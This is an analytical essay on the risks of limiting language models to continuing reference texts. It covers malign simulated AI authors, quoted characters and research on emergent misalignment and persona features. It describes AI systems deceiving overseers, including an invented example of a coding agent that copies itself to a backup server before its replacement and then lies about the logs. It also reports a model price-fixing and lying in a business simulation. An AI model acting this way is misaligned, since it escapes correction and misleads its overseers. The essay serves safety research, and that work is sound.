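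Critics have also attacked the proposal on practical grounds. Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio about it, mentions doubts that the method would be as technically solid in practice, and a worry that it will arrive too late because frontier models are advancing quickly and are expensive to match. *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that a successful version would run into the same kind of alignment failures as AI agents.

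The Predictor gives probabilities for statements, so anyone who wanted the 2067 textbook would still need a way to decide which statements to include and where to put them. In LawZero's design, the generator would do this. It proposes hypotheses, arguments and narratives, and Fornasiere and colleagues say it doesn't have to be as neutral as the Predictor, because the Predictor checks its output. If the Predictor checks only whether each sentence is true, the employee's entry on the Tarrow Dam would pass. To catch the employee, the user would also have to ask the Predictor about the dam's defects, or ask what a reader of the entry would wrongly come to believe.

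## When the likeliest author is an AI

The training data of a recent model contain a great deal of AI writing, much of it in the even, explanatory tone of a reference work. An encyclopedia heading doesn't show whether a person or an AI wrote the entry under it, so a model that continues the heading may be predicting what another AI would write. If that AI is malign, the model is imitating the kind of agent that supporters of the restriction want to keep out, even though the prompt is impersonal.

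### The essay by "an AI writer"

Hubinger and colleagues found a mild case of this in GPT-3.5. The model wrote a bland essay under the heading "The future of AI", saying that AI is growing more sophisticated, may put many people out of work and could serve nefarious purposes. The words "This article was written by" followed the essay, and the model completed them with "an AI writer". Hubinger and colleagues infer that, at least by the end, the model assigned most of its probability to the essay having an AI author.

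They also give reasons for caution. The model had been through post-training, which may have biased it towards calling itself an AI. They had set it to pick the likeliest token every time, which should always give the same text, and it did so when they tried again that day. When they came back later, it gave different text. And when the words "This article was written by" came straight after the heading, the model answered "Sophia". (That is a woman's name, but also the name of a well-known robot, so even this answer is ambiguous.)

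The answer may have changed because the model treated its own essay as evidence of an AI author, or because a line about authorship at the end of an article is typical of articles by AIs. Only the first cause would affect an ordinary encyclopedia entry, which has no such line.

In the leaded petrol example, text that a model samples from its own predictions doesn't, on average, raise the weight it gives to any source. But that result assumes the model samples at random from accurate probabilities. Always picking the likeliest token produces text that is more predictable than human writing. Even with random sampling, Hubinger and colleagues suspect that a capable model will be better at recognising machine text than at avoiding it, because some things are easier to check than to produce. If so, the longer an entry gets, the more evidence of a machine author the model will find in what it has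 already written.

AI text has recognisable habits. Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) found in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* that em dashes had become about twice as frequent on web pages since 2023, and that use of words such as "delve" and "testament" had more than doubled.

### Chess games and alignment solutions

Hubinger and colleagues expect the problem to grow as AI improves. More AI writing on the web raises the starting probability that an AI wrote any given text, and better AI makes high quality a sign of an AI author. An exceptionally strong game of chess almost certainly came from exceptional human players in 1990, but by 2022 a sufficiently strong game almost certainly came from a computer. A chess record is just a list of moves, about as impersonal as text can be, yet the quality of the moves is enough to identify the player as a machine.

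A chess program is harmless, but a user might ask for a full solution to the alignment problem, dated one year from now. People are very unlikely to find one that quickly, so the model may predict that the most likely author is a deceptive AI that wrote an apparent solution to manipulate its readers. That AI would only have to publish the document somewhere, and the model would then output its best guess at the text to people in the present.

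For this to happen, the model only needs to represent the possibility that such an AI exists or will exist. The AI doesn't have to exist or appear in the training data. Hubinger and colleagues therefore expect models to predict malign superintelligence before any exists.

### How unlikely a text can a user ask for?

Hubinger and colleagues derive a limit from this. Let $m$ be the probability the model gives to the existence of a malign AI that can fake any text. Let $q$ be the probability that this AI would produce the text in the prompt, and $h$ the probability that people would produce it if there were no such AI. Then

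$$\frac{p(\text{the AI wrote it})}{p(\text{people wrote it})} = \frac{m \times q}{(1-m) \times h}$$

Hubinger and colleagues set $q$ at roughly one, because a superintelligent AI that could predict users' prompts could make the world match them. The table uses that value and an invented $m$ of 1 in 10,000.

| Chance that people would produce the text ($h$) | Odds, AI to people | Probability that the AI wrote it |
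|---|---|---|
| Practically certain | 1 to 10,000 | 0.01% |
| 1 in 100 | 1 to 100 | 1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 100 to 1 | 99% |

An ordinary chemistry entry belongs in the top row. People write such entries whether or not a malign AI exists, so finding one is no evidence that the AI exists. Even 0.01 percent is an overestimate, because people would still write most chemistry entries in a world that contained the AI. The bottom row is for a text that people would almost never manage to write. The two texts could have the same layout and sober prose, so the danger depends on how much the user asks for and hardly at all on the genre.

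The formula applies to the text in the prompt, not the text the user hopes to get. Anyone can type the heading of a textbook from 2067, as the forum commenter did, so $h$ is fairly high for the heading alone. The model can then continue with an ordinary human attempt at such a book, which may not be very good. The risk rises when the user adds evidence that the book is excellent, such as the signed testimonials that Hubinger and colleagues suggest for ruling out jokes. People would rarely earn those testimonials, so each one lowers $h$, but an AI that can fake anything can supply them easily. Generating a hundred versions and keeping the best has a similar effect, because it also selects for quality that people seldom reach.

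### Whose probabilities, and which AIs?

These probabilities are the model's, and users may not know them. Hubinger and colleagues consider prompts describing a nuclear war that sets AI research back, so that surviving researchers can work for years with no malign AI around. If a model with detailed information about international politics assigns such a war a much lower probability than the user does, the prompt may fall below the limit without the user noticing. Uncertainty about what other AI laboratories have already built could also make $m$ quite high. Training hardly tests a model's probabilities for one-in-a-million events, so a real network's estimates of $m$ and $h$ could easily be wrong by a factor of a thousand in either direction.

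The formula also leaves out harmless AIs. Suppose the model assigns a probability of 1 in 1,000 that a well-meaning AI exists and writes the textbook. That is ten times the figure for the malign AI, so the malign AI's share drops from 99 percent to about 9 percent. A user could try to make a well-meaning AI author more likely by adding to the prompt that developers have agreed on a safer way to build AI. But the user would need a good idea of what that safer way is, and the addition makes the whole prompt less likely.

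Hubinger and colleagues suggest that a model given an unusually good piece of alignment research might also infer a more ordinary explanation, that the whole field is further along. People would then be much more likely to write the textbook, so this possibility sets a lower bound on $h$.

The forum commenter who proposed the 2067 textbook questioned $q$ instead, doubting that in most futures where AI destroys the world, Elsevier, a large scientific publisher, would still be in business and publishing malicious safety books. If only one in a thousand of the malign AIs would release such a book through a publisher, the odds in the bottom row fall from 100 to 1 in favour of an AI author to 10 to 1 against.

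This reply is good if the AI has already taken over, because it would then have little use for textbooks. It is weaker if the AI is still trying to take over, because publishers would still be operating, people would still be reading, and a respected book would be a good way to influence them. The publisher might not know that an AI wrote the book. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) found that newspapers seldom tell readers when AI helped write an article, and a name on a book's cover is no better guarantee of a human author than a byline is. The reply probably lowers the risk by a large but unknown factor. But odds of 1 to 10 would still mean a 9 percent chance of a malign author, which is far too high for a book on how to make AI safe.

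### Trying to exclude the AI author

Hubinger and colleagues describe several ways to make an AI author less likely. Most help a little, but none removes the limit.

A prompt could describe a disaster that destroys computer chip factories. This lowers the chance that somebody builds a malign AI later, but it can't lower the chance that one already exists and has faked the reports of the disaster.

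Developers could train a model only on text from before some date, when a malign AI was less likely to exist. This helps, but the model then lacks all later knowledge. They could also remove AI-written text from the training data, hoping the model learns never to predict it. The filter would have to catch nearly all of it, since any AI text that gets through teaches the model that such text is possible. A malign AI could also persuade people to write what it wants, and their text would pass the filter.

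A user could split a large task into many modest requests, each for something a person might write. But if every request has an independent chance $p$ of drawing on a deceptive AI, the user can expect to encounter one after about $1/p$ requests, or 10,000 requests if $p$ is 1 in 10,000. The user also can't feed the answer to one request into the next, because the improbability would build up again. A year of research that appears overnight is even less likely than a year of research that takes a year.

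A more general difficulty is that asking for texts from the future is fairly safe if malign AIs are unlikely to exist by then, but very dangerous if they are likely to exist. As Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge, the method would then work only where things were going to turn out well anyway, unless something else stops the model from predicting text written by such an AI.

The remaining option is to ask for less. They suggest trying increasingly ambitious prompts and stopping when the answers no longer improve, because asking for more than the model can deliver adds risk without any benefit. Restricting prompts to ordinary reference entries is a strict version of this advice. It keeps the user in the top row of the table, as long as the entries are ones that people would write anyway.

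### How much text AIs write now

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that in August 2026 about 24 percent of web pages contained text that an AI had written or edited. Among pages only in English, the share was 32.8 percent. The overall share was growing by about 8 percentage points a year, up from 4.6 points a year in 2023 and 2024. These estimates come from a sample of 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that developers often use for training data.

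Bestvater and colleagues used the same archive and reported that one detection program flagged substantial AI writing or editing on only 10 percent of English pages in July 2026. Visokay and colleagues used the same program, added a second for English pages, and corrected for both the AI text that the programs miss and the human text that they flag by mistake. The two studies' estimates differ threefold, so any such figure is rough.

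Both studies found much less AI text on the kinds of sites a reference-work prompt might imitate. The table shows the percentage of pages with AI text in 2026.

| Ending of the web address | Corrected estimate, all languages | Flagged by one program, English |
|---|---|---|
| .com | 29.5 | 9.4 |
| .org | 14.6 | 4.6 |
| .edu | 6.1 | 1.0 |
| .gov | 5.8 | 0.8 |

The corrected figures for .edu and .gov are probably a little too high. They had risen by only 4.9 and 4.0 points since December 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so the other one to two points of each are presumably error that the correction didn't remove. Visokay and colleagues also found less AI text on the sites that other important sites link to most. The share was 11.6 percent in the most heavily linked group, which includes Wikimedia's sites, and 27.5 percent in the least linked group.

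A provenance tag with a government or university address should make an AI author several times less likely than a tag with a company's address. This advantage may shrink, because new pages contain more AI text than old ones. Bestvater and colleagues at the Pew Research Center found AI writing on over a third of the pages published since ChatGPT's release. That figure covers only pages with a publication date, and they note that just 10 to 15 percent of pages have one.

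Genre seems to matter within a single publication too. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* compared opinion pieces with news articles from the same three newspapers in the summer of 2025. The opinion pieces were 6.4 times as likely to show AI use (4.56 percent versus roughly 0.7 percent). This suggests that AI may be used less often for plain factual writing than for argument, though newspapers may differ from encyclopedias.

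These percentages affect how readily a model attributes a text to some AI. They are not estimates of $m$, because nearly all of the AI text on the web presumably comes from ordinary chatbots whose users wanted a product description or a blog post. Once the model attributes a text to an AI, it has to predict what that AI is like, and it can draw on stories about paperclips and AI takeovers as well as the product descriptions.

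### Wikipedia's bots and its ban

Programs wrote encyclopedia articles long before ChatGPT. According to *Machines in the Margins* (2025), the first Wikipedia bot created articles from United States census data. Programs generated more than half of the articles in the Serbo-Croatian and Vietnamese editions, and a single user generated over a million articles in the Egyptian Arabic edition. A program that inserts a town's population into a standard sentence has no goals, so it is not dangerous for a model to predict that such a program is the author.

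English Wikipedia now forbids most uses of chatbots. In early 2025, staff at Wiki Education, which trains new editors, saw more and more article text with the hallmarks of AI, as they describe in *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing*. Adair (2026) reports in *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* that an earlier guideline only stopped editors from generating articles from scratch. On 20 March 2026, editors accepted a stricter rule that also covers existing articles.

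Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026) quotes the two exceptions to the ban. Editors may use a language model to suggest basic copyedits to their own writing, provided they review the changes and the model adds no content of its own. They may also use one to translate articles from other languages.

Nobody seems to have published a 2026 figure for English Wikipedia comparable to those for the web. The ban should keep the share of AI text lower than it would otherwise be, but it depends on volunteers noticing such text. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content* quotes a complaint that reports about language models were already overwhelming editors before the ban. Editors are most likely to catch careless text with invented sources. A malign AI capable of faking anything would write like a careful editor, so the ban is least effective against it, even though it is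 the author that matters most. An encyclopedia heading with no web address fits the AI-written Grokipedia as well as Wikipedia.

### The assistant as author

With a post-trained model, the likely AI author is the model's own assistant persona. Most people use these models through a chat window. If someone asks for an encyclopedia entry on lead, it appears as the assistant's reply, so the chat format makes the assistant the author. Marks and colleagues argue that such a system's behaviour depends largely on the assistant's character.

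That character can pursue goals. In a simulation where Claude Opus 4.6 had to maximize a business's profit, it fixed prices with other sellers and lied in negotiations to cut its costs. A reference entry on lead contains no such goal. The evidence is mixed on how much of the model's character carries over into impersonal prose.

Marks and colleagues give an example that reads much like a page from a textbook. Asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered with headings and short points about evolution and the brain, but it wrote of "our ancestors" and "our biology", as if it were human. They attribute this to the many human characters in the training data from which the assistant comes. The slip is harmless, but it shows that an explanatory format doesn't completely hide the speaker.

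They also gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, outside any conversation, the title of a set of instructions for making anthrax, the first step, and the number 2. A pure predictor would have continued with the second step, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed the subject every time. As in the coin test, the assistant's preferences affected text outside its own replies. This made the output safer in both cases, but there is no obvious reason why a persona with bad aims would have less influence.

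Marks and colleagues, however, say that post-trained models writing outside a conversation usually produce text very much like a base model's, with no sign of consistent goals. They regard the coin and the anthrax instructions as rarer exceptions. Both involve mass poisoning or a biological weapon, and the assistant has very strong preferences about those. It presumably has no preferences about facts such as the melting point of lead.

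A more informative test, which nobody appears to have run, would use reference entries in which the assistant might have a stake, such as those on its developer or on laws regulating AI. Researchers could give the openings of these entries to a base model and its post-trained version, then compare which facts each leaves out.

Omissions may not require a dishonest author. Marks and colleagues imagine a network that can simulate Alice, who is informed about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train it to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to simulate an Alice who lies, or it could switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. Bob's entry on the Olympics would be sincere, so a reader who looked for signs of deception in its author would find none, because the deception would lie in the choice of author.

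If the assistant is the author, an entry's safety depends on how developers trained the assistant. This may be better than relying on an unknown contributor, because developers can question the assistant in thousands of situations but nobody can question the dam company's employee that way. Marks and colleagues also cite research finding that the network's internal representation of the assistant is close to those of helpful human professionals, the sort of people one would want to write an encyclopedia.

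But training can also make the character worse by accident. Marks and colleagues cite other research in which models trained to write insecure code in answer to simple programming requests later expressed a desire to harm humans. They argue that someone who slips flaws into other people's code is more likely to be malicious in general, so the training made the whole character more malicious. If a user asked such an assistant for an entry on lead, the same character would still be the author.

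The assistant's character may also not remain a good guide indefinitely. Anthropic says in a summary of its *persona selection model* that it is less confident the theory will hold for future systems, since longer and more intensive post-training might make them less like simulated characters. Marks and colleagues had not noticed the theory getting worse during 2025, when developers greatly expanded post-training, but they offer this only as an impression. If a network acquired its own goals, its entries could serve those goals even if their implied author was a harmless chemist.

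## Narrators, quoted speakers and characters inside the text

An encyclopedia entry on leaded petrol may well quote an oil executive who wants people to keep buying petrol. A model that continues the entry has to predict the executive's words during the quotation. So a goal-directed speaker can re-enter the text even if its author has no bad intentions, and descriptive works contain many such speakers.

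### How people get into descriptive text

The table lists the common ways in.

| Part of the text | Whose words or choices the model predicts | What brings back the description |
|---|---|---|
| Quotation | The speaker | The closing quotation mark |
| Sample dialogue | Each speaker in turn | A vocabulary list or the author's comments |
| Case study | The people facing a decision | The author's analysis, if there is one |
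| Exercise for the reader | A student, or whoever wrote the answers | The next exercise |
| Biography | The subject, at each choice | The next date or event |
| History told by a participant | The narrator | Often nothing before the account ends |
| Reproduced AI transcript | An AI | The author's commentary afterwards |

Even a short quotation can be risky, because a model often can't recall the real words. If the entry reaches "The company's president told reporters that" and the actual sentence was rare in the training data, the model has to make up something the president would plausibly have told them, as a publicist would.

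The model's task in writing a sample dialogue depends on what the speakers want. In a French course, a tourist asks for a room with a shower. In a handbook for negotiators, a buyer hides the highest price she would pay, and the model has to keep track of that price while writing lines that don't reveal it.

Case studies are riskier than they look. A business-school case typically describes a manager's problem and stops at the decision, which the students have to make. The analysis is often in a separate note for teachers, so a model that reaches the end of the case may have no description to return to, and the most likely continuation may be a plan written from the manager's point of view. An exercise such as drafting a persuasive letter has the same effect, but the answer usually ends early, when the next numbered exercise begins.

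Biographers and historians can convey a character's thoughts without quoting them. "He would have to move the money before Friday, and his brother must not hear of it" is grammatically the narrator's sentence, but the plan and the worry are the man's. Literary critics call this free indirect style, and a program that looks for quotation marks would miss it.

Julius Caesar's account of his war in Gaul is a harder case. Caesar writes about himself in the third person, so the book reads like an impartial record of marches and sieges, although he was a politician with enemies in Rome. If a history textbook reprints a long extract, nothing inside the extract prompts a model to return to the textbook author's voice. A model continuing the extract has to choose, as Caesar would, which setbacks to mention and whom to blame.

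### When a quotation doesn't close

A closing quotation mark is itself something the model has to predict, so the return to description is only probable. Suppose that a quotation in an ordinary entry has a one in three chance of closing at the end of each sentence. It will still be open after ten sentences about 1.7 percent of the time. Suppose also that the model gives a 1 percent probability to the page being a reprinted speech, in which the chance of closing is only one in forty per sentence. (All these numbers are invented.)

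Each sentence that doesn't close the quotation is then evidence that it is a reprinted speech. The probability of a speech rises from 1 percent to about 31 percent if the quotation is still open after ten sentences, and to about 75 percent if it is still open after fifteen. Only one sample in forty reaches ten sentences, but in those samples the closing mark becomes less and less likely to appear, and the speaker may go on for pages.

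### A chapter on deceptive AI

AI transcripts deserve a longer example, because the user who wants a textbook on AI safety is likely to meet them. Here is the opening of an invented section:

> An AI system deceives its overseers strategically when it gives them a false belief because that belief helps it to reach a goal.

This definition passes the tests of form, stance and purpose. It fails the subject-matter test because it is about an AI system, which can have goals, but a textbook on alignment could hardly avoid that subject. The text might continue as follows.

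1. Textbooks usually follow a definition with an example, so the model writes that a transcript from a test of a coding agent will illustrate the point. It adds some background. The agent had read that a newer system would replace it on Friday, and it then copied its own files to a backup server.
2. This introduction makes an honest reply from the agent very unlikely. The author has promised an example of deception, and an agent that owned up would spoil it.
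3. The transcript begins. The overseer asks whether the agent has changed anything on the backup server, and the next line starts with the agent's name and a colon. The model now has to write what the agent would say. To do this well, it has to work out what the overseer can check and which lie would survive the check. A flat denial is a poor lie if the server keeps a log, and a remark about the usual nightly copy is a better one.
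4. The overseer asks to see the log. The agent needs a second lie that fits the first, and perhaps a reason why the log is missing.
5. The transcript ends and the author comments on it. The model is once again predicting someone who wants students to understand deception.

The text may never reach the fifth step, because sampling may stop at a length limit in the middle of the transcript or the transcript may just run on. Test transcripts of coding agents also contain commands. If the model writes a command as the agent's next line, and a scaffold runs anything that looks like a command, the textbook agent's command will run on a real computer.

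In the 2020 forum discussion about what could go wrong if a future GPT wrote alignment posts, one participant imagined the model writing a post about mesa-optimizers and starting to simulate one midway through. A mesa-optimizer is a system produced by training that pursues its own objective, which may differ from the one its developers trained it for. The participant didn't explain how the simulation would start. The invented chapter suggests that it wouldn't require a malfunction, because at the third step the accurate continuation of the textbook is the speech of a deceptive agent.

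The danger of that speech depends partly on where the transcript comes from. If the textbook's author invented it, the agent's lies are at most as convincing as she could make them, and probably less so, because she wants students to see through them. If she copied it from a real test, the lies are as convincing as the real agent's. A chapter dated 2067 might quote an AI far more capable than any person, and a sufficiently capable model would generate its best approximation of that AI's words. Calling the transcript "fictional" in the introduction would therefore be a simple precaution, though a very capable author could still invent an agent that lies well.

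### The defence from quotation marks

Philosophers distinguish between using words and mentioning them. A grammarian who gives "Get out!" as an example of an imperative isn't telling anyone to leave. One could defend the restriction in the same way. The agent in the transcript is lying to a fictional overseer about a fictional server, and the author's commentary explains the lie a few lines later. On this view, a text that only mentions a schemer isn't dangerous.

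This seems right for the lie about the backup server, because nobody outside the transcript could act on it. But the same forum participant gave two other examples where quotation marks wouldn't prevent harm. In one, a post warns about extremely persuasive arguments written by AI and includes one as an illustration. In the other, a post explains in detail how a hostile AI could take over the world, and terrorists who read it notice that most of the plan doesn't need an AI.

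An argument that would persuade a reader can still do so when it is quoted, and a quoted program still works if a reader copies it out and runs it. The defence therefore covers only speech that affects nobody outside the story. A capable schemer in a transcript could easily produce speech that affects readers without intending to. If it argues to its overseer that shutting it down would be cruel, everyone who reads the chapter also reads that argument.

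A network that writes a villain's lines might carry some of the villain's traits into the surrounding commentary, or into whatever it writes next, whereas a person who reads such lines aloud normally drops the role at the end of the scene. Some relevant experiments put text about bad behaviour into a prompt, while others train a network on it, and only the effects of training carry over into other texts.

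### Bad advice in the prompt

*Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides the best test of the prompting effect. Afonin and colleagues had earlier shown that a few examples of bad behaviour in a prompt could make a model misbehave on unrelated subjects. But those prompts always presented the examples as the assistant's own answers and ended with a blank for the next answer, so the model was both shown bad advice and prompted to produce more.

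Liu and colleagues put eight pieces of reckless financial advice, or eight pieces of dangerous advice on extreme sports, in a prompt for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, a Google model. In one version, the advice appeared as the assistant's answers to questions. In the other, the same answers appeared word for word as excerpts from documents to consult. They then asked the model 64 questions, many of them on other subjects, and had a second model judge the replies.

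When the bad advice appeared in documents, fewer than 1 percent of the replies were misaligned. When it appeared as the assistant's answers, the rate was 30.0 percentage points higher for the financial advice and 31.6 points higher for the sports advice. The gap was about as large on the 35 questions unrelated to money, physical danger or similar topics. The model that had seen the bad answers as its own recommended that someone who felt isolated after moving abroad cut off support and force a sink-or-swim adjustment. The model that had seen the same answers in documents suggested learning the language gradually and getting to know people.

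Questions and answers had no effect if a label presented them as negative examples or as cases involving third parties, so the format alone didn't cause the misaligned replies. But when the researchers asked the model to continue in the style of what it had read, even the documents led it to give misaligned replies 68 percent of the time. The same request had no such effect when the documents contained safe advice.

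This supports the defence, because a model can read bad advice in full without taking on the adviser's character, provided that the prompt presents the advice as something to consult. The difference between mentioning advice and using it seems to be large for this model.

The effect of in-prompt examples is strong in a few models and absent in others. Grok 4.1, made by xAI, showed a smaller gap of 10.9 points for financial advice. Liu and colleagues found no gap in GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 or Qwen3.5, and no consistent one in several smaller open models, even with 128 examples. Most of the smaller models refused or became incoherent. Quoting only the Gemini figures therefore gives a misleading picture of the field.

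Transcripts may be less safe than other document formats. In a further test, the researchers formatted new questions, chosen because they tend to bring out bad traits, in four ways. The document versions produced no misaligned replies in seven of eight combinations of format and subject. In the eighth, sports advice formatted as a transcript, 11.4 percent of replies were misaligned. This is a single result from a few sets of examples, but that combination is the one most like the chapter on deceptive AI.

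These experiments also used post-trained models, which read the material and then answered as an assistant. A base model has no separate turn for its answer. It will most likely continue with more commentary if the prompt ends after the author's commentary. But if the prompt ends with the deceptive agent's name and a colon, the base model is in a similar position to Gemini when it had a row of bad answers and a blank to fill. So where the prompt stops may matter more than what it contains. Nobody seems to have run the comparison on a base model continuing a textbook.

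It would also help to know how well the models write the quoted character. Liu and colleagues measured whether bad behaviour spread beyond the examples, so a model could pass their test perfectly and still supply a skilful lie at the third step of the chapter.

### Features for characters

Work on training suggests why a quoted character and a misbehaving assistant might be related. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o further on wrong advice in one subject at a time, such as health, law or car maintenance. The model then misbehaved on other subjects too, which researchers call emergent misalignment. After training on bad car-maintenance advice, for example, it answered a request for ways to make money quickly by suggesting a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme.

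To find out what the bad training had changed, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal state into features, each of which tends to be active on a certain kind of text. From its 2.1 million features, they picked 1,000 that had become more active after the training. They then strengthened each one in the original GPT-4o to see whether the model misbehaved. Ten features had the strongest effect.

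They named the most powerful one the "toxic persona" feature. In ordinary web text, it is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character, and weakening it in the badly trained models suppressed their misbehaviour. Among the other nine, one is active on sarcasm in reported speech, another on sarcastic remarks by fictional characters, and a third on first-person narrative.

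So GPT-4o uses some of the same internal features to represent a quoted villain and to act like one. This weakens the defence that relies on quotation marks, because mentioning a character and being one aren't fully separate inside the network. But the misbehaviour in these experiments came from further training or from directly altering the network's internal state. Wang and colleagues didn't show that GPT-4o misbehaves after reading a villain's speech in a prompt, and the results with documents in prompts suggest that many models would not.

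A related result is more encouraging for the restriction. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* describes a feature, labelled "explanatory content", that lost more activity than any other when bad training made a model misaligned. Strengthening it brought misbehaviour in the misaligned models below 1 percent. Supporters of the restriction hope for something close to this effect from explanatory prose in a prompt. But the researchers again altered the network directly, and explanatory prose may activate the feature much less strongly.

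In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) searched a million web pages for those that activate features like these, using four open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. The top pages included first-person accounts of abuse, sarcastic opinion posts, and descriptions of villains on fan sites. Many fan-site pages about villains are written as encyclopedia entries, describing a character's history and powers in the third person, and would do fairly well on the tests of form and stance.

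Vetter and colleagues then trained three of the models on cleaned-up pages of this kind, each paired with a suitable question. This did not reliably make them misaligned. The highest rate of misaligned answers was 4.6 percent, and in that run 32 percent of the answers were incoherent. When another model rewrote the same content as new questions and answers for training, the rate reached 10.4 percent, with fewer than 10 percent incoherent. Randomly chosen pages rewritten in the same way gave 4.0 percent for the same model and settings, so the content about villains did raise the rate, but only once the text had the form of an assistant's replies.

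Vetter's team suggest that further training may attach an existing character to the assistant's role without creating a new one. That would fit the prompting results well. In both training and prompting, text about bad people has little effect when it only describes them, and much more when it appears as the assistant's own conduct. The evidence from training is weaker because the human-written pages damaged the models' ability to give coherent answers.

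### Descriptions of AI in the training data

Descriptions of AI systems may be an exception. A model trained on thousands of documents that describe AIs deceiving people might learn to predict deception from any AI, including the one whose replies it generates. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* calls this possibility self-fulfilling misalignment.

For *Alignment Pretraining*, researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters almost from scratch, on about 550 billion tokens each, so that they could control the text about AI in the training data. One version was trained on ordinary web text. For another, the researchers removed most of the text about AI and about villainous non-human minds such as HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Other versions were trained on ordinary text plus invented documents, about 1 percent of the total, in which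 AIs behaved either badly or well. These documents included research papers, news articles, textbook chapters and film summaries. The researchers also tried adding the invented documents only in a short final stage.

They then told each model that it was an AI and gave it a choice between two actions, one of them misaligned but useful for gaining power or avoiding shutdown. The table shows how often the base models picked the misaligned action. Only the first set of questions matched situations in the invented documents.

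| Text about AI in training | Matching questions | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most of it removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents on bad AIs, throughout | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents on bad AIs, final stage only | 74% | 68% |
| Extra documents on good AIs, throughout | 9% | 6% |
| Extra documents on good AIs, final stage only | 1% | 1% |

Descriptions of bad AIs probably do more than a little harm, even though the rise to 51 percent was modest and didn't carry over to the other questions. Documents of the same sort raised the rate to 74 percent when they came in the final stage, and the effect spread to questions they hadn't covered.

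After post-training, the model trained on text about bad AIs throughout became less misaligned than the ordinary model (27 against 35 percent on the matching questions, without a system prompt). The model trained on such text only at the end remained worse, at 46 percent. The researchers suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to target in post-training, but they have no firm explanation. They trained each version only once because of the cost, and the test used a choice between two written options, which is very different from deceiving an overseer in a real task.

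Researchers also rewrote old novels to include admirable AI characters, for example by giving Huckleberry Finn a steadfast AI companion. These stories reduced misalignment far less than the factual-sounding documents did. Perhaps the stories devoted too many words to scenery, or the factual documents more closely resembled the test questions. In training, plain description affected the model's behaviour more than fiction did, though one might expect such a seemingly harmless genre to affect it less.

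Impersonal documents can also change values that have nothing to do with AI takeover. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on about 3,000 invented documents, many in the style of institutional reports. The documents presented animal welfare as something competent organisations take into account, without ever telling the reader to care about animals. The model scored 77 percent on a test of compassionate reasoning about animals, against 40 percent for a model trained on questions and answers with similar content. However, the first model had learned from about 27 times as many relevant tokens, and its advantage disappeared after further training on 5,000 unrelated examples.

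All of this concerns the expectations about AI behavior that a model learned from its training data. It doesn't show that one chapter about deceptive AI in a prompt will make a model deceptive. When the transcript reaches the agent's name and a colon, the model uses those expectations to write what comes next. They might determine whether the agent is honest in a chapter with a neutral title, such as one on coding agents, but in a chapter on deception the author has already decided that.

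A prompt can also trigger misbehaviour that a model learned in training. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes models that researchers trained on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code. The researchers then tried to repair the models, for example by mixing in harmless data or adding harmless training afterwards, but the misbehaviour returned when test questions contained cues from the original training. A model with such a flaw could continue chemistry entries faultlessly for years, but a programming textbook with a listing that resembled the insecure code might trigger the misbehaviour, even if no one in the book was scheming.

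### Narrower rules

A user could try to keep characters out, for example by banning dialogue, avoiding AI as a subject, or stopping sampling at the first quotation mark. Each rule excludes subjects that people want to read about and still leaves some characters in.

A ban on dialogue would exclude the transcript in the chapter on deceptive AI, but the author could still summarise it. "The agent replied that it had only run the nightly copy, and then deleted the log" contains the same lie, and the model had to work out the same strategy to write it. The summary is probably still safer, because it is shorter, it contains no command for a scaffold to run, and a persuasive speech loses much of its force when a narrator reports it in a sentence. The rule would have to cover the model's output as well as the prompt, since the invented chapter began with only a definition.

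Avoiding AI as a subject deals with the character that worries Hubinger and colleagues most, but the rule is hard to apply. AI now comes up in entries on banking, radiology and chess, so a model can arrive at the subject from a prompt that never mentions it. The word list for *Alignment Pretraining*, which also covered sinister non-human minds, flagged 9.3 percent of the documents in the main training collection. The rule also doesn't exclude human schemers. An entry on a famous fraud can require as much planning from the model as one on a deceptive AI, although the schemer has only human abilities.

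Stopping at a quotation mark is the easiest rule to automate, and it ends the text before the quoted speaker says anything. But quotation marks also surround titles and technical terms, so the program would cut off many harmless entries. It would also miss block quotations, which often have no quotation marks, transcripts, which usually mark speakers with names and colons, and all free indirect style. A better program would look for a change of speaker in any format, but it would have to guess in cases like the man moving his money.

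The results with bad advice in prompts suggest a milder rule. A user could end every prompt in the author's own voice, outside any quotation, and label any quoted material as a third party's words. Liu and colleagues pressed Gemini to continue the bad advice, either directly or by claiming a false authority, and tested each attack with the financial and the sports advice. Between 40 and 56 percent of the replies were misaligned. When a system message told Gemini to treat the quoted block as untrusted evidence, none of the 105 replies in any of the four combinations was misaligned. A base model has no system message, so a user would have to rely on the wording of the text or on a provenance tag. This rule is very easy to follow, but it only governs how the continuation starts, and the model can still open a new quotation two paragraphs later.

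A military history with no AI, dialogue or quotation marks would satisfy all of these rules. Any test of wording would classify "The general left his fires burning and marched in the dark, because the enemy's scouts counted fires" as plain description. But to write a next sentence in which the scouts have stopped believing in the fires, the model has to predict what a clever general would do.

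## What the restriction costs in usefulness

A team that only lets its model continue reference works loses much of what people now use language models for. Some losses are obvious, such as the ability to book a train. Others appear only later, when someone trusts a wrong entry or tries to restore the missing functions.

### Which uses survive

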